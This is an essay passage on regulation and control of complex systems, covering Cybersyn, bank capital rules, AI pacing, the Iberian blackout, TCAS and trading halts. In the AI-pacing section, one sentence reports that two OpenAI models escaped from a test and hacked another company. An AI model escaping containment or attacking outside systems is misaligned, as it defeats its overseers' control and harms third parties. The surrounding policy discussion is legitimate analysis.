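Each operating unit contains the same five functions on a smaller scale, so a factory is a viable system within a company, and a workshop is one within the factory. Beer accepted that senior managers could never match the variety of what happened below them. He therefore wanted the units to deal with most disturbances themselves, so that the managers' limits would not limit the organisation. Managers would step in only for disturbances the units had not resolved, or when the whole organisation was in danger.

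Beer had a chance to apply it in Chile. The government of Salvador Allende, a socialist elected in 1970, was rapidly taking over companies and had few people who knew how to run them. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young official at the state development corporation, wrote to Beer for help, and Beer arrived in November. The project, Cybersyn, had four parts: a telex network that connected factories with Santiago, software to analyse their reports, an economic simulator, and an operations room where officials would discuss the results.

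Factories sent in figures such as output, stocks and absenteeism, and a computer in Santiago checked them for changes too large to be ordinary variation. In Beer's design, a warning went to the factory first. Its managers had a fixed time to solve the problem, and the warning went up to the next level only if they failed. The centre therefore needed to know only about problems that the levels below had not solved in time.

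The project's software calculated no prices and allocated no goods, though critics have seen the project as an attempt at planning by computer and Mises Wire presents it as Lange's idea put into practice. The simulator remained experimental, and officials built a prototype operations room but never used it for the regular running of the economy. According to the historian Eden Medina, by May 1973 the system included, at least to some degree, about a quarter of the nationalised companies, which earned about half of the sector's revenue.

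The telex network proved the most useful part. In October 1972, a strike by truck owners opposed to Allende threatened to stop the supply of food and fuel. The government used the telexes to find out where there were shortages, which roads were open and which trucks it could still use. People at the factories and in Santiago exchanged messages day and night and redirected supplies as conditions changed. Participants later gave the network much of the credit for the government's survival. But the strike ended in November after Allende had brought military officers into his cabinet, so it is uncertain how much the network contributed.

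The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could find out whether the full design worked. Even a complete Cybersyn could have done little about Chile's largest problems, which included hostile foreign governments, a divided country and prices rising by several hundred per cent a year. But the strike does show that the telex, a fairly old technology, could let people respond in ways they couldn't before, because it let them reach those who had the information they needed.

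The project also left open who would choose the goals. Beer liked to tell how he had explained his model to Allende function by function. He was about to say that the last one, policy, was the president, but Allende interrupted with "At last, the people." The telexes and the software would have worked whether the president or the people set policy.

### Where distribution fails

Distributing decisions works least well when the people who make them don't bear the consequences. Without a tax, the price of coal reflects the cost of mining it but not the damage from burning it. Suppose a country suffers 1 per cent of the world's damage from climate change. A measure that costs it £10 million and prevents £100 million of damage worldwide is worthwhile for humanity, but saves the country itself only £1 million. Every government can have excellent local knowledge and still reject such a measure.

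Ostrom thought that cities and regions shouldn't wait for a global treaty, because they could gain local benefits such as cleaner air and learn from one another's policies. She also recognised that polluting industries might move to places with weaker rules. Local action can therefore begin to reduce pollution, but it can't by itself ensure that total pollution falls.

Direct links between people can also spread a disturbance. Bar-Yam (2016), in *From Big Data To Important Information*, gives a simple model of a market with two kinds of trader. Some buy when the price, P, is below the level that supply and demand would justify, P<sub>e</sub>, and sell when it is above. Others follow the trend, buying when the price has just risen and selling when it has just fallen. The price then changes by:

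P(t + 1) − P(t) = −a(P(t) − P<sub>e</sub>) + b(P(t) − P(t − 1))

Here a is the strength of trading that pushes the price towards its proper level, and b is the strength of trend-following. If a is 0.2 and the price starts 10 above its proper level, then without trend-followers the gap shrinks to 8, then 6.4, and on towards zero. If b is 1, the price falls past the proper level and keeps swinging above and below it, completing a cycle about every fourteen periods. If b is any larger, the swings grow. The traders all respond to the same information, but that information now partly reflects what other traders are doing. Bar-Yam reports that a fuller version of the model matches the bubbles and crashes in world food prices.

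In terms of the complexity profile, the trend-followers have too much coordination of the wrong kind. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam illustrate the more general danger with a hundred ladders, each with a one-in-ten chance of falling. If the ladders are independent, the chance that all of them fall is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. Tying them together makes each one less likely to fall, but creates a real chance that they all fall at once. Banks that insure one another against small losses may run a similar risk of failing together.

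Some harms call for a single response across a whole country or the whole world. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam warn that a government can be too decentralised to deal with problems that need national coordination. But the coordinated response can be simple. They class producing and delivering vaccines as a large-scale, low-complexity task because health workers do the same thing for nearly everyone, whereas managing individual patients' cases requires local variety. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was also simple in outline. Governments agreed to phase out a list of chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and firms in each country found their own substitutes. A hierarchy can handle such tasks even if Bar-Yam's ceiling is real, because the part that everyone must do together is simple enough for a few people to understand.

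The hardest tasks are both large in scale and complex. In a severe pandemic, for example, closing schools keeps some nurses at home, so hospitals can staff fewer beds, and that affects how soon shops can safely open. A central authority may not keep up with all these effects, and local authorities may choose measures that work against one another. Direct contact between the groups involved solves only part of the problem. In the organisation with 1,000 departments, each can learn what it needs from all the others in under two minutes. But if every department has two possible actions, and the result depends on the whole combination, they still have to choose among 2<sup>1000</sup> combinations. Better communication will not be enough unless they can rule out most of these in advance.

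## Can simple rules regulate a complex system?

Following a simple rule and ignoring the details can rule out most combinations in advance. Haldane and Madouros (2012), then at the Bank of England, argue in *The dog and the frisbee* that agencies should regulate banks this way. A physicist would need equations for wind and spin to work out where a frisbee will land, but a dog runs at whatever speed keeps its angle of gaze to the frisbee roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros think finance is too hard to predict for detailed rules to work, and they tested this on the banks that failed in the crisis of 2007–09.

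### The case against complicated rules

The Basel accords are international rules on how much capital banks must hold. Capital is the owners' stake in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The first accord, in 1988, was 30 pages long and had five risk weights, so a supervisor could check a bank with pen and paper. The second, in 2004, ran to 347 pages and let banks estimate risks with their own models. The third, in 2010, ran to 616 pages. Over a generation, the number of calculations for a large bank rose from fewer than ten to several million.

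Applying such rules takes a lot of people. Britain had one financial supervisor for roughly every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980, and one for every 300 in 2011. Haldane and Madouros also estimate that complying with Basel III would take over 70,000 full-time jobs in Europe. That figure is rough because it applies the upper estimate for one midsize bank, 200 jobs, to about 350 banks of different sizes.

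Their main objection is statistical. A bank's credit model may rest on 20 to 30 years of data, barely one cycle of boom and crisis, and a model of market risk on less than five. Anyone who estimates thousands of parameters from so little data will mistake accidents of the period for lasting patterns, which statisticians call overfitting. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, explain it with a standard formula:

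prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains on average over many samples, usually because the model leaves something out. Variance is how much the model's estimates change from one sample to the next, and noise is what no model can predict. Extra parameters tend to reduce bias but increase variance, and with little data the increase can be larger than the reduction.

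Haldane and Madouros generated artificial asset prices from a known formula and then forecast their volatility to show how much data a complex formula can need. With less than about two years of daily data, a simpler formula forecast better than the true one. The true formula forecast better only with more than 400 years of data. In Ashby's terms, an overfitted rule has many responses, but many of them match noise, so they add variety without adding mutual information with the disturbances.

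Detailed rules also give banks more to exploit. In *Why simple and robust regulation is the way to reduce financial complexity*, Kay (2014) blames much of the complexity of modern finance on regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm replaces one transaction with another that has much the same effect but is regulated less strictly. Ashby's table has a fixed list of disturbances, but banks can create new disturbances after reading the rules.

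Simple rules are open to gaming too. A bank that must hold the same capital against every asset has a reason to buy the riskiest ones, because they usually pay more. Aikman and colleagues accept this but think supervisors can spot gaming more easily when the rules are simple.

### Which numbers picked out the failing banks?

Haldane and Madouros compared two measures of a bank's strength. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets and treats every asset alike. The risk-based ratio gives risky assets more weight than safe ones. They studied about 100 banks worldwide with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. During the crisis, 37 of these banks failed, meaning they went into resolution or needed government intervention.

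The failed banks had started with leverage ratios averaging 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a difference significant at the 1 per cent level. The risk-based ratios of the two groups did not differ significantly. But among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed, the risk-based ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not.

Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations for the reversal. American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have pushed them towards riskier assets because the ratio does not measure risk. Alternatively, the risks of small banks may be easier to estimate, so detailed risk weights work better for them.

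To test whether simplicity could help even with small banks, they fitted a model with five standard indicators (capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity) to random samples of the American banks, then used it to predict failures among the rest. With samples of 100 banks, the model did worse than any single indicator, and worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it beat that assumption but still not the liquidity indicator alone.

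This is good evidence of overfitting, though the smaller samples make the test very hard. About one bank in twenty failed, so a sample of 100 contains only about five failures for estimating the effects of five indicators. An agency with records on thousands of banks would have more failures to work with.

Aikman and colleagues later extended the research on large banks to 116 banks in 25 countries, of which 42 failed. With hindsight, the best warning threshold for the leverage ratio was 4.15 per cent. It would have flagged 74 per cent of the banks that failed and 35 per cent of those that survived, a gap of 39 percentage points. For the risk-based ratio, the gap was only about 22 points.

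They also built a decision tree of four questions. It flags a bank at once if its leverage ratio is low, or if its stock market value is too low for the risks it holds. It clears any other bank that borrows little from other financial institutions, or whose loans aren't too large compared with its deposits. The tree caught 82 per cent of the failures but also flagged half the survivors. On banks held back for testing, such trees did about as well as a standard regression using the same numbers. The tree caught the Swiss bank UBS at the first question, although other figures for UBS looked healthy. It missed the American bank Wachovia because none of its questions covered risky mortgages.

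Aikman and colleagues point out that the risk-based ratios for 2006 still followed the first Basel accord, which had only a handful of weights. Haldane and Madouros used figures from the same date, so the measure of capital they call the most complex was also fairly simple. This weakens the case against complicated rules, because both tests compare one weight with a few and do not show how the models with millions of parameters would have done.

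A number that predicts bank failure may also stop predicting it once banks have to meet a target for that number. This effect, known as Goodhart's law, may be why the leverage ratio did worse for American banks in both studies.

### Cases that a simple rule misses

Aikman and colleagues had to use a simulation to test the newer rules. They took default rates on corporate bonds from 1920 to 2011 and reshuffled them in ten-year blocks into 100 artificial histories, each 100,000 years long. They calculated how much capital three sets of rules would have required against corporate loans. Basel I sets one capital requirement for all such loans. The standardised version of Basel II sets a few, which depend on credit ratings. The third approach uses a bank's own estimates of default, here based on the previous five years. Its designers meant losses to exceed capital in only 0.1 per cent of years.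 The table gives the share of years in which losses exceeded capital under each set of rules.

| Loans | Basel I | Basel II, standardised | Basel II, bank's own estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical portfolio | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| B-rated (risky) | 1.2% | 0% | 1.9% |
| CCC to C (riskiest) | 30% | 18.7% | 6.4% |

For a typical portfolio, the banks' own estimates failed ten times as often as intended. After a few calm years, the last wave of defaults drops out of the data, so required capital falls before the next wave arrives. The simple rules did better partly because they required about 50% more capital. But the standardised rule still performed better when the researchers scaled it down to the same average capital.

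The simple rules did badly on the riskiest loans, because a single charge for all companies is far too low for those close to default. Combining a simple rule with the banks' own estimates worked well. When Aikman and colleagues set a minimum for the estimated default rates, the banks' estimates led to no failures except on the riskiest loans, and generally required less capital than the standardised rule.

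Two of Haldane's colleagues at the Bank, Noss and Murphy, made a general case for complex rules in *The Dog and the Boomerang* (2017), arguing that some risks are too complicated for simple rules to capture. Suppose a bank holds one contract that gains £10 million for every percentage point by which two-year interest rates rise, and another that loses £10 million for every point by which ten-year rates rise. If both rates rise by a point, the bank loses nothing. In 2012 the Basel Committee tried to cover large portfolios of this kind with a rule that based the capital charge on a fixed percentage of the contracts' total face value, so even a contract that cancelled out a risk increased the charge. Portfolios that had never made serious losses now needed enormous amounts of capital, and officials worried that banks would stop trading the contracts through clearing houses, which guarantee both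 sides of a trade.

Another simple rule, letting all gains and losses cancel, would be too lax. It would require no capital for the two contracts, but the bank would lose £10 million if only ten-year rates rose by a percentage point. The rules that replaced the fixed percentage sort exposures into three groups: under one year, one to five years, and over five. They let gains in one group only partly offset losses in another. Noss and Murphy call this "appropriately complex".

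### When can a rule be simple?

Kwak (2012) described the argument over simple and complex rules as mostly "a shouting match over broad principles". Some people say that simple rules are harder to game, and others that a complicated world needs complicated rules. Ashby's law supports neither as a general principle, because it constrains how varied a regulator's responses must be, not how long its rule is. The dog's rule fits in one sentence but produces many responses, because the dog changes its speed every time the frisbee changes course.

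A rule with few responses can also work if it prevents most disturbances, as a ban does, if a buffer absorbs them, or if people accept a less precise outcome. Bank capital is a buffer that absorbs losses from mortgages, fraud or currency swings without anyone having to tell them apart. And a supervisor who only wants a bank to survive the year needs to know far less about it than one who wants its capital to match its risks exactly.

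Simple rules fail when different cases need different responses and nothing else compensates for the difference. A company close to default needs a higher charge than a safe one, and a hedged portfolio needs a lower charge than a one-way bet. The useful question is therefore how many distinctions matter and how many the data can support. The two sides disagree less about this than their papers' titles suggest. Haldane and Madouros would keep different charges for broad classes of asset, and Noss and Murphy accept three groups of interest rates.

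It also matters whether a simple rule replaces the complicated ones or is added to them. When Haldane presented the paper, Erkki Liikanen, the governor of the Bank of Finland, asked which he had in mind. According to the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* (2012), Liikanen thought that using both could make sense but would not be simple. The Basel Committee has since used both. Trapanese, in *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty and systemic risk*, considers the final version of Basel III a step towards simplicity. Among other changes, it limits how far banks can use their own models to reduce their requirements. The limit is simple, but a bank that uses models now has to calculate its requirement in two ways.

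### What it costs to reduce variety

**Bans** remove disturbances at the source. Haldane and Madouros like bans because they don't depend on estimates that may be wrong. They cite the 37-page Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking in the United States. One reader of Noss and Murphy's post suggested that an agency could forbid banks to hold hedged portfolios in any form that might endanger the bank, instead of calculating the right amount of capital for them.

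A ban stops useful activities along with harmful ones, and may push both into firms that the agency does not supervise. Defining what a ban covers can also be complicated. The Volcker rule of 2010 was meant to stop American banks from trading on their own account, but a bank that buys shares to sell to customers also owns them for a while. The rule therefore had to define which trades were banned, and the consultation document alone was 298 pages long.

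**Standards** reduce how many kinds of things people have to deal with. When a fire destroyed much of central Baltimore in 1904, engines came from other cities, but many of their hoses did not fit the local hydrants. A common coupling would have let any crew use any hydrant. But everyone who uses the same design also shares its faults, as happened with the CrowdStrike update in 2024. A standard can also lock in a poor design, because nobody wants to be the first to change.

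**Buffers** work against many kinds of disturbance, including unforeseen ones, but they tie up resources that are idle most of the time. Basel III set a minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent, so a loss of just over 3 per cent of assets could wipe out a bank's capital. Haldane and Madouros calculate that the largest banks would have needed more than 7 per cent to guard against failure in the crisis. About 4 per cent would have given the best balance between missing weak banks and flagging sound ones. Banks whose owners have to put up more of their own money may lend less or charge more for loans. A buffer also runs down, so a second shock can do more damage if it comes before the buffer is refilled.

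**Modules** keep a disturbance in one part of a system from affecting the rest. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon told a parable of two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if he puts it down to answer the telephone, it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. With a 1 per cent chance of interruption at each step, Hora needs about 1,200 steps on average to finish a watch, and Tempus needs about 2.3 million.

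In Simon's nearly decomposable systems, parts interact strongly within modules and weakly between them. In a block of well-insulated flats, for example, the rooms of one flat soon reach the same temperature, but heat passes slowly between flats. Someone adjusting the heating in one flat can ignore the neighbouring flats over an hour, and even over a winter needs to know only roughly how warm they are.

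This can make an impossible problem easy for a regulator. The 1,000 departments with two possible actions each had 2<sup>1000</sup> combinations. If they form 100 groups of ten that don't affect one another, each group has only 1,024 combinations, so there are 102,400 to check in all. If the groups affect one another slightly, the best combination for each group will still usually be close to the best for the whole.

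Separate modules can't easily support each other. Texas's electricity grid is largely separate from those of its neighbours, so the state could import little power when cold weather shut down many of its power stations in February 2021. Modules that are formally separate may also still be connected. Lehman Brothers was an investment bank that took no ordinary deposits, but when it failed in 2008 the damage reached ordinary banks through the markets in which they borrowed.

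**Slowing a system down** gives its regulator more time for each response, as insulation did for the laboratory attendant. Trials delay the sale of new medicines so that doctors can find side effects in hundreds of patients before millions take the drugs. Because of the delay, some patients die waiting for drugs that work.

### Should AI development slow down?

Several leaders of the AI industry now want a way to slow their own work. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, thinks AI is advancing much too fast for governments to keep up. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

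In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of such companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" this work. They want to be able to slow down if necessary, but did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that both companies welcomed the letter. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models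 had escaped from a test and hacked another company.

Neither company committed to slowing down in its statement. OpenAI told CNN that it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that the industry may have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden around these new capability levels".

Gold also reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an international standards body to help set protocols for new AI models. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, have endorsed the idea. Such a body would not slow development by itself, but companies that agreed on a pace would need someone to define it and check that they kept to it.

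The letter's signatories themselves raise the obvious objection, which is competition. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI says each company and country has an interest in going as fast as it can, even if humanity would be better off going slower. An agreement that only some companies join may achieve little. If four of five equally advanced companies halve their speed, the most advanced AI still improves at the fifth company's full speed, and that company may be the least careful.

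Slowing down also delays whatever good AI would do, such as finding new medicines or fixing software flaws. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what people do with it. The signatories want time to deal with emerging risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. If nobody does any of this in a year, society has lost a year of benefits and is no better prepared.

Enforcement may be the hardest part. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its electricity use, but a better algorithm leaves no such trace. Some signatories have doubts. The Decoder reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become sprawling. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

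A limit on automated AI research would also need a definition of that research, and could become as complicated as the Volcker rule. For instance, an agency would have to decide whether a program that finds bugs in a researcher's code is doing AI research or only helping with it, and every company near the limit would have a reason to say its program was only helping.

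## How well do automatic regulators already work?

People have little time to act when a power grid is collapsing or two airliners are on a collision course, so they already leave the first response to automatic regulators, which follow a fixed procedure. Power grids, aircraft and stock markets have relied on them for decades, and official inquiries have examined the regulators' worst failures.

### Keeping a power grid steady

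The current in a European grid alternates at 50 hertz (cycles per second). A grid stores hardly any electricity, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. When a power station fails, the remaining generators make up the difference with energy from their rotation, which slows them down. The frequency then falls across the whole grid, so every generator can detect the shortage without a message from a control room.

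The response comes in stages.

1. Within seconds, a governor on each participating generator measures the fall and lets in more steam or water in proportion to it.
2. Over the next few minutes, a central controller orders more power until the frequency is back at 50 hertz.
3. If the frequency still drops to about 49 hertz, relays start to disconnect blocks of customers, which engineers call load shedding.

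In continental Europe, the governors together add about 3,000 megawatts (MW) for a fall of 0.2 hertz:

ΔP = −15,000 MW/Hz × Δf

If a 1,500 MW power station fails, the frequency therefore settles at about 49.9 hertz. The governors can't bring it back to 50, because they add no extra power at 50. The central controller can, because it is an integrator, like the one that removed the water bath's constant shortfall. People decide how much reserve to hold and which customers to disconnect first, and they replace the reserves the machines have used.

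Voltage is harder to control because it differs from place to place. It depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it. In a conventional power station, an automatic device senses the voltage and adjusts the generator's magnetic field within about a second. People choose in advance which stations will be running to do this. In Spain in 2025, they also switched the shunt reactors by hand.

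### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

The blackout followed a successful intervention. Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid, and operators damped the swings by cutting exports to France and reconnecting lines within Spain. This left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. The operators called in another power station to help control the voltage, but the station needed an hour and a half to start (Government of Spain, 2025). The table is based on pv magazine and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's report.

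| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces disconnect another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins |
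| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

Spain's wind and solar plants generally absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. Suppose a solar farm absorbs 20 units while producing 100 MW. If it cuts production to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 units, which raises the voltage even if it was already too high. A farm that disconnects absorbs nothing, so each disconnection raised the voltage and helped cause the next. In Ashby's terms, the plants' response carried no information about the disturbance.

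The safety margin was also small. Spanish rules let the main grid reach 435 kilovolts and required some generators to stay connected only up to that same level. Many plants had protective devices that acted earlier than the rules allowed. According to Modern Power Systems, the main grid near Granada was at only 417.9 kilovolts when the first transformer disconnected.

The control room had unused equipment that could have helped. ENTSO-E found that about 58 per cent of the shunt reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the swings briefly lowered the voltage, and reconnecting them by hand took longer than the collapse did. Operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid required and what generators were supplying.

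Load shedding worked as its designers intended, but they had designed it for a shortage of generation. By 12:33:18 Spain had lost about 2,500 MW, a loss within the range that Europe's frequency reserves are meant to cover. Disconnecting customers did not lower the voltage. It may have raised the voltage, according to the Spanish government's chronology in WattClarity's *News Release on the blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* (2025). The panel's simulations indicate that heavier rotating generators would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid, but that more reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade.

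The panel could not explain every disconnection. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's complaint that some plant owners had no fault recordings to provide. Blame is also disputed. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), blamed power stations that did not absorb reactive power as required. The government's inquiry concluded that the operator had scheduled too few stations, that those it scheduled had underperformed, or both.

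The Iberian blackout is better evidence of too little automation than of too much. *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, from heise online, points out that automatic protection disconnected Spain from France quickly enough to keep the rest of Europe supplied. The panel recommends switching shunt reactors automatically and making renewable plants respond to voltage. Acosta's *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (2026) reports that by 30 October 2026, Red Eléctrica had approved 15 of the 32.5 gigawatts of eligible renewable capacity for voltage control.

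### Collision avoidance between aircraft

Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart. If they fail, airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). About once a second it sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, works out their distance from the delay in the replies, and reads their altitude from the replies themselves. It then estimates the time left before the closest approach:

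time left ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

Two airliners flying head-on at 250 metres a second each, 17.5 kilometres apart, will meet in 35 seconds. At cruising altitude, the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, warns the pilots of traffic about 48 seconds before a potential collision. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The two aircraft's systems exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The pilots then have about five seconds to start the manoeuvre, which in most aircraft they fly by hand.

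On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a Boeing cargo aircraft were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, under Swiss air traffic control. At 21:34:49 the controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the instruction to climb, but another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The two aircraft, both descending, collided at 21:35:32, killing all 71 people on board (German investigation bureau BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

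Either regulator would probably have prevented the collision if the other had not existed.

| | Boeing descends (TCAS) | Boeing stays level (no instruction from controller) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev climbs (TCAS)** | Miss | Miss |
| **Tupolev descends (controller)** | Collision | Miss |

The controller could not see the TCAS advisories on his screen, and TCAS had no record of his instruction. He was also working alone at two screens, during maintenance that had disabled his visual collision warning and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to ring him, but could not get through.

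FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators criticised the Swiss air traffic service most widely and also found the international rules on TCAS ambiguous. They concluded that a crew must follow a TCAS advisory at once and tell the controller afterwards. *Investigation Report May 2004*, a copy of their text posted on a pilots' forum, explains that checking with the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid a collision. International rules now give the advisory clear priority.

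People still sometimes break the rule. According to a summary that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on the same forum, two aircraft passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally near Bern in 2011. One crew followed TCAS at first, then switched to the controller's instructions. Some newer airliners can fly the TCAS manoeuvre on autopilot, which removes that choice unless the pilots intervene.

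### Trading halts and the flash crash

A trading halt responds only to prices, and only by stopping trading. Under current American rules, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 share index since the previous day's close stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent stops it again, and one of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. For a single share, computers calculate a band around its average price over the last five minutes. If the price is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. People use the pause to find out what has happened and decide what they are willing to pay.

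The rules for single shares were introduced after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, most of it within minutes. The index soon recovered much of the loss and closed 348 points down (MarketWatch, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*, 2010). The two American agencies that supervise these markets traced the fall to a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500). His program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time (WatersTechnology, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*).

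According to the agencies' summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a feedback loop explains how a $4.1 billion sale could cause such chaos. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly passed them on to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This rapid trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster, although few people wanted to keep the contracts. The program finished in 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken the same trader more than five hours.

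At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. Shares had no equivalent safeguard that day. Trading in them would halt across the market only after a 10 per cent fall, slightly more than the Dow's largest fall. As many firms withdrew from the market, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

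The agencies' account may be incomplete. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-Mini market with large orders he meant to cancel, and prosecutors linked his trading to the crash. But the feedback loop doesn't depend on who started the fall. The selling program controlled its share of the volume as instructed, but its instructions didn't include avoiding a price crash.

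Trading halts have had mixed results since then. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7 per cent rule stopped the American market on four days, and trading resumed each time without another collapse like that of 2010. On 24 August 2015, however, nearly 1,300 pauses in individual shares and funds made it harder to price the funds, because some of the shares they held were not trading. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and withdrew it after four days. The prospect of a halt may have encouraged people to sell while they still could.

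### What automation leaves to people

Automatic regulators handle the frequent cases and leave the rare ones to people, who get little practice at them. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how this can add to an operator's problems. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate what they can and leave operators the rest. The operators must then watch the machine and take over when it fails.

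Few people can watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that fade without use and a detailed sense of what the system has been doing, which is hard to acquire during an emergency. Bainbridge concluded that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

Air France Flight 447 fits her description well. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, who had little training in flying by hand at high altitude, pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

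Restarting a grid after a blackout is another rare task that people have to perform. After the Iberian blackout, operators tried to rebuild the Spanish grid from power stations that can start without outside electricity, but this failed in several areas, and they had to bring in power from neighbouring areas instead. Some regions waited up to 16 hours. Spain's competition agency called the recovery "swift and effective", but found that nobody had ever tested the whole process and that some of the stations in the plan were unavailable (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

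Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on control during each shift, or frequent practice in simulators. The ENTSO-E panel also wants realistic restart tests at least every three years. But practice helps mainly with faults that someone has thought of. It also takes the most effort relative to its use where automation works best, because operators there almost never need what they practise. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) looked for Bainbridge's ironies in three fields that depend on technology and found them still present, although the technology had become faster and more reliable.

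### Are some accidents inevitable?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought better training and design could not remove the danger entirely. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable, though possibly rare, in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, in which small faults combine in ways nobody expected and operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, in which one event quickly leads to the next, with no slack in between.

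Perrow's main case was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but its light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency supply.

An organisation needs people on the spot who can investigate and improvise when interactions are unexpected. Tight coupling leaves no time for that, so the organisation also needs responses that are fixed in advance and carried out immediately by everyone. These needs conflict, and Perrow thought no organisation could fully meet both. Automation provides the fast, preset responses, but only for faults that its designers foresaw.

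The Iberian blackout partly supports Perrow. The operators' attempts to damp the swings helped raise the voltage, rooftop solar panels that they could not monitor were disconnecting, and the grid fell out of step with Europe only 22 seconds after the first large disconnection. But much of this was foreseeable. The investigating panel considered the solutions already technically feasible, and Power Magazine reports that it found very similar causes behind a 2024 grid failure in south-eastern Europe. Perrow's theory is hard to refute, though, because he could answer that causes usually look preventable afterwards and that the next accident will combine different ones.

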